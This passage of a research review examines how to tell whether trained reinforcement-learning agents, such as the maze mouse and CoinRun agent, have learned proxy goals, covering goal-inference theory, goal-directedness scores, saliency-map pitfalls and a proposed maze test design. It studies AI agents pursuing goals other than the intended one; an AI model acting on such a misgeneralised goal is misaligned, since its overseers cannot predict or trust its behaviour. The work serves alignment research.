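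The definition was tried on four kinds of path in a 20-by-20 grid. The table gives negative logarithms, so a smaller number means the description fits better. Longer paths tend to have larger numbers, so the useful comparison is within a row.

| Path | $-\ln p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\ln p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, policy walks to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
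| Goal moved, policy walks to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| New start, policy moves at random | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, policy walks to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

In the second row, the difference of 15.9 means that the path is about 8 million times ($e^{15.9}$) more probable under the agent description than under the device description. The policy also misses the reward, so it meets the definition. In the third row, the device description fits better by a factor of about $e^3$, or 20. If both descriptions start out equally likely, the probability of "agent" is about 0.05. Rounding could explain why the table gives a slightly higher value, 0.0674.

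The calculation classifies the incompetent policy as a device by a narrow margin, although no one found a mechanical rule behind its moves. The device description did about as well as assuming pure chance, which gives fifty moves in four directions a negative log probability of $50 \ln 4$, or 69.3. The agent description did slightly worse. The calculation therefore puts aimless wandering in the same category as a simple reflex.

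Langosco and colleagues also generated these paths from rules instead of recording them from trained networks. The calculation confirms that the definition separates the intended cases, but it doesn't test the maze or CoinRun agents.

The verdict also depends on which descriptions the researcher allows. Orseau and colleagues drew a path that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device description scored 64.5 and an agent description with a single fixed goal scored 92.1, where lower is better. When they allowed the goal to change along the way, the agent description of the same path scored 30.3.

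An object that turns whenever it meets a wall counts as a device, although an observer might say that it wants to avoid walls. The CoinRun agent that kept moving right could also count as a device, since "go right and jump over obstacles" is close to a table of reactions. In that case, CoinRun, the best-known example of goal misgeneralisation, might not meet the formal definition.

In a goal-removal test, reward is always low, so any policy that travels purposefully would count as misgeneralising, even one that always fetches cheese when cheese is present.

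The calculation is manageable on the grid because there are at most about 400 candidate goals, and a program can work out the best moves towards each. For pictures of mazes, a candidate could be any object, colour, region or combination of these, and it is hard to decide beforehand how much weight each should get. Langosco and colleagues mention training a new network on each candidate goal and comparing its behaviour, but call this intractable. One of their training runs took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, so even 400 candidates would take about 12,000 hours.

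### Many goals fit the same moves

Even if an agent description is better than the alternatives, the researcher still has to decide which goal belongs in it. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring what an agent values from what it does. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two reasons why the answer is not unique.

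One reason behaviour can't fully identify an agent's goal, representational unidentifiability, is mostly harmless. An agent that values four squares at 1, 2, 3 and 4 makes the same choices in every environment as one that values them at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, just as prices in cents lead to the same purchases as prices in dollars. Amin and Singh also include in this category an agent that values everything equally. No behaviour can rule out such an agent, because it may do anything.

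That last case is usually a technicality, but it matters in a maze without cheese. A mouse that values only cheese has no reason to prefer one move to another there, so walking to the corner is consistent with that goal. Strictly, then, a removal test cannot exclude the goal the designers intended.

The other reason, experimental unidentifiability, is that the environment may not force a choice between two goals. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent takes the shortest path to square x from everywhere in a maze. It may value only x, or it may also value square y a little and pass through it whenever that adds no steps. Mazes with new walls distinguish the two. In one, the agent's route shows that it values y, and in another it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.8, y must be worth at least about a fifth of x ($0.8^7 \approx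 0.21$).

An experimenter who can design any environment needs few experiments to learn how much an agent values each square. In Amin and Singh's method, the experimenter first has the agent choose between two squares, testing many pairs at a time, to find the squares it values most and least. For each remaining square, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst squares, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. Those odds show how much the agent values the square. Each round halves the remaining uncertainty, so the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of squares. For 100 squares and an accuracy of 1%, about 21 experiments are enough.

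Real mazes don't allow such free choices, so Amin and Singh also simulated an experimenter who could only build walls. On a 10-by-10 grid, one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, the best method's largest error in valuing a square averaged more than 5 points. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many remaining explanations as possible reduced the largest error to 0.27 after 25 mazes, compared with 0.97 for randomly chosen mazes.

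The case for designing mazes around the rival explanations is strong. According to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), most earlier work had inferred rewards from one fixed environment.

The gains depend on two assumptions, that the agent values the same things in every environment and that it always acts in the best way to get them. The n = 5 mouse doesn't fit them well, since in some mazes it stops short of both the cheese and the corner. But Amin and Singh's method works best when the experimenter can see the agent's choice at every square, and a frozen network makes this possible. Researchers can read the mouse's choices from an arrow map, but they couldn't get the same information by watching a rat.

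### What past behaviour can rule out

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how much an agent's behaviour in training can reveal about what it will do in a new environment. They assume that the agent has a model of the world that is correct about the effects of its actions in training, and that it chooses whatever the model predicts will turn out best.

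Bellot and colleagues give the example of an AI system that chooses between treatments A and B for patients whose blood pressure varies. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one value. The researchers constructed two models of the disease that agree on everything observable in training. For the new patients, one model predicts that A works for 80% and B for 20%, and the other predicts 40% for A and 80% for B. An observer can't know which model the system has learned, so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

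In the simplest version of their result, the observer can be sure that the system will prefer A to B only if

$$P_A(z, \text{success}) + P_B(z, \text{failure}) > 1.$$

Here $z$ is the new condition, and $P_A(z, \text{success})$ is the share of training cases given treatment A in which the condition happened to hold and the treatment worked. In the example, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. With the treatments swapped, it is 0.2, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment.

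So if the condition held in at most half of the training cases for each treatment, the sum cannot exceed 1, and the observer can't rule out anything. A maze without cheese never occurred in the mouse's training, so the corresponding sum would be zero. Observing the agent in several environments tightens the bounds. If the observer knows only that something will change, and not how, they can't rule out any decision, whatever the agent did in training.

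These bounds also assume that the observer knows the agent's goal, which is uncertain when the agent may have learned a proxy. Without an assumption about how the proxy relates to the reward, behaviour in training places no limits on the agent's preferences in new situations. Even assuming a close relationship helps only a little. If at least 90% of the cases that count as successes under the reward also count under the proxy, the lower limits on the agent's preference for A over B and for B over A are −0.64 and −0.82, where −1 means no information. The limits were −0.4 and −0.8 when the observer knew the agent's goal.

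These are worst-case results, which allow for every world model that fits the data, however strange, but training doesn't pick networks that way. Brown and Young predicted most of their agents' preferences correctly by modelling how their networks learn. Useful predictions are therefore possible, but they require information about training as well as behaviour.

### A score for goal-directedness

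The agents-and-devices comparison asks whether a goal explains behaviour better than a reflex does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better it does than chance. For a candidate goal, they imagine a family of agents that pursue it with every degree of success and are otherwise as random as possible. They pick the member of this family that best predicts the real agent's decisions, and score it by

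$$\text{MEG}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\ln \pi'(D) - \ln \frac{1}{k_D}\right)\right].$$

$\pi$ is the real policy, $\pi'$ is a member of the imagined family, and $k_D$ is the number of options at decision $D$. MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness".

In the simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The imagined agent that best predicts the mouse also does so 80% of the time, which gives an average log-probability of $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 = -0.50$. Random guessing gives −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the goal predicts its moves just as well.

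When the maze contains no cheese, every policy scores 0 for cheese-seeking, because no move affects whether the agent gets cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, treat this as a problem for behavioural definitions, because wandering becomes indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. MacDermott and colleagues say the score should be read as a measure of evidence, and the zero is defensible on that reading. They add that a lack of evidence for a goal is not evidence that the goal is absent. A researcher can learn something from a removal test only by scoring the agent against some other goal, such as reaching the corner, and has to think of that goal first.

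The wording of the goal affects the score. MacDermott and colleagues calculated the best policy for a small grid in which the goal region covered between one and four squares along each of two edges. As the region grew, the policy's score for reaching it fell, because more policies would reach it by accident. When a program searched for whatever goal fitted the policy best, the score stayed high, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares. Similarly, the n = 5 mouse could score differently for identical paths depending on whether the goal is worded as "reach the top-right region" or "reach the square two below the corner".

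Any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for the "goal" of making exactly the moves it makes. A small change in the policy can also change the score greatly. Two mice whose policies differ only at the starting square may spend the rest of their runs in different parts of the maze, and the score depends on where they go.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that there is no general way to settle how an agent's goal should be worded. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or cheese now rather than later. They also imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Langosco and colleagues found something close to a real case when a network they had trained on a yellow line went to a yellow gem. Swapping objects can show which description predicts behaviour better, but there is always another swap to try.

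They also doubt that researchers can read goals from a network's internals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given the networks' weights did no better than chance at identifying which task each had been trained on. This result does little to undermine the maze experiments, in which researchers measured activations, edited them and saw the mouse change course.

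On one view, a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. A researcher who accepts this can still make useful claims. "The mouse goes to the corner" is a good description to the extent that it predicts the mouse's behaviour in untried mazes.

### How the test itself can mislead

Removing the target changes the network's input, and that change may itself affect the agent's behaviour. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) distinguishes editing an image's pixels from editing the game's state and letting the game draw the image. Painting over the cheese may leave traces that the game would never draw. Deleting the cheese from the game's list of objects avoids those traces, but the network still receives a kind of maze that was absent from its training.

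A researcher can estimate the effect of unfamiliarity by putting a neutral object in the cheese's place. If the mouse takes the same route with the object as with an empty square, the route probably doesn't depend on the details of the picture. The researcher also needs to check that the object is neutral, since a yellow gem would attract some networks. It is safer to use several objects whose colours have little in common with the target's, and to confirm that the network can detect them but isn't attracted to them.

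An incompetent agent can look like one without a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a remedy by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who first measure what an agent can do and then compare its behaviour with the best it could do with those abilities. For the mouse, this means running each maze with cheese in its usual region and separately reporting the mazes the mouse still can't solve. A mouse that never visits the bottom right may be unable to get there. Putting cheese there is a fair test of that ability only if the mouse pursues cheese, but researchers can also use an artificial activation to steer the mouse toward that corner.

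The choice of which steps to score also matters, because runs without a target continue to the time limit. If a mouse reaches the corner at step 60 of 500, 88% of the run comes after it arrives, and an average over the whole run would mostly reflect this later behaviour. The researcher should decide beforehand what to score, such as the first turn at the decision square or the first region the mouse enters, and compare runs with and without cheese over the same number of steps.

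A few hand-picked mazes can show that a behaviour is possible, but not how common it is. If a mouse went to the corner in all three of three randomly sampled mazes, the true rate could still be as low as 37%, at the usual 95% confidence. That lower limit would rise to 74% after ten out of ten and 97% after a hundred out of a hundred. Trim and Grayston designed their mazes by hand, so these limits don't apply to their results. Researchers can avoid this problem by having the program generate the mazes and by fixing the rules for excluding any of them before seeing what the mouse does.

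Testing a network in more mazes also can't show whether another training run would produce the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviours they describe were consistent across several random seeds, so their main results are less likely to depend on a single run. Findings about a single network, such as the channels in the n = 5 mouse, need repeating in other networks.

### What saliency maps can support

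Saliency maps make it easy to explain a result after the fact. Atrey and colleagues looked at 90 papers and found that 11 of them contained a total of 46 claims that used saliency maps to interpret the behaviour of game-playing agents. Only three of these claims came with more direct experimental evidence, and for one of the three, that evidence was more saliency maps.

Atrey and colleagues then tested some interpretations themselves. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and according to a well-known account, trained agents learn to aim through a tunnel in the wall of bricks. Their agent's saliency map was bright at the tunnel, which seems to support that account. But when they moved the bricks sideways or reflected them, the brightness at the tunnel changed with the tunnel's position, even though the tunnel was still there. The map therefore couldn't show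 that the agent had learned to recognise tunnels in general.

In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, a maze game with enemies, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure. Researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The score's brightness stayed much the same in every case, but the agent's performance fell by different amounts. The score therefore influenced the agent, but the maps gave almost no indication of how.

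They recommend treating a saliency map as a source of hypotheses and stating each one so that an experiment could refute it. Trim and Grayston saw a bright area at the top right while the mouse moved right. The hypothesis would be that the network has learned to locate the maze's top-right corner and that this makes the mouse go there. To test it, they could use smaller mazes, whose top-right corners lie elsewhere in the picture, and wall off the corner in some of them. If the hypothesis is right, the mouse's destination should change with the corner. If the bright area moved but the destination did not, the map would have been misleading.

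### A sound test

A better test would start with several hundred randomly generated mazes, each with a decision square. Many of them should have a route to the corner that begins with a step left or down, since ordinary forks barely separate a place-seeker from a directional rule. The researcher would prepare four versions of every maze, with identical walls:

| Version | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Cheese in its usual region | Checks that the mouse can solve the maze |
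| Cheese down a side branch | Shows whether the mouse passes up cheese it could have had |
| No cheese | Shows where it goes without a target |
| Neutral object down the side branch | Separates the loss of the cheese from the change to the picture |

In the version without cheese, the researcher can also record how often the mouse steps on the square where the cheese would have been. This gives a baseline for how often the mouse would reach the cheese by accident.

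Before running any tests, the researcher should write down what each of the five explanations predicts for every version, which measurement will decide between them, and what result would count against the favoured explanation. Otherwise almost any route can seem to confirm that the agent prefers the corner, even one that stops several squares short of it.

Matched mazes make the comparison more sensitive because differences in layout cancel out. Suppose the mouse's first destination differs in 40 of 400 mazes when the neutral object is added. Some of these changes will be due to chance, because the program draws each move at random, but chance changes should go towards the corner and away from it about equally often. If the mouse switched away from the corner in 30 mazes and towards it in 10, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 0.2% of the time.

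Researchers should then repeat the whole procedure on perhaps ten networks that differ only in their random seed, and report the result for each network as well as the average. An average of 70% could mean that every network goes to the corner in most mazes, or that seven always do and three never do, which would need different explanations. If all ten go to the corner, at least 74% of networks trained this way probably do.

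As a last step, the researcher can intervene inside the network by repeating Mini and colleagues' comparison between subtracting the cheese vector and deleting the cheese. This check suits a study of many networks because a program can calculate the vector for each one, whereas someone has to find the cheese-tracking channels by eye.

Finding what draws the mouse to the corner requires a different edit. The researcher could silence a suspected corner signal in mazes without cheese, then test the same edit on routes to other places that require the same moves. If the signal only encodes "go up", silencing it should disrupt the upward stretches of any route. If it represents the corner as a destination, the mouse should stop heading there but still move up a corridor to reach cheese.
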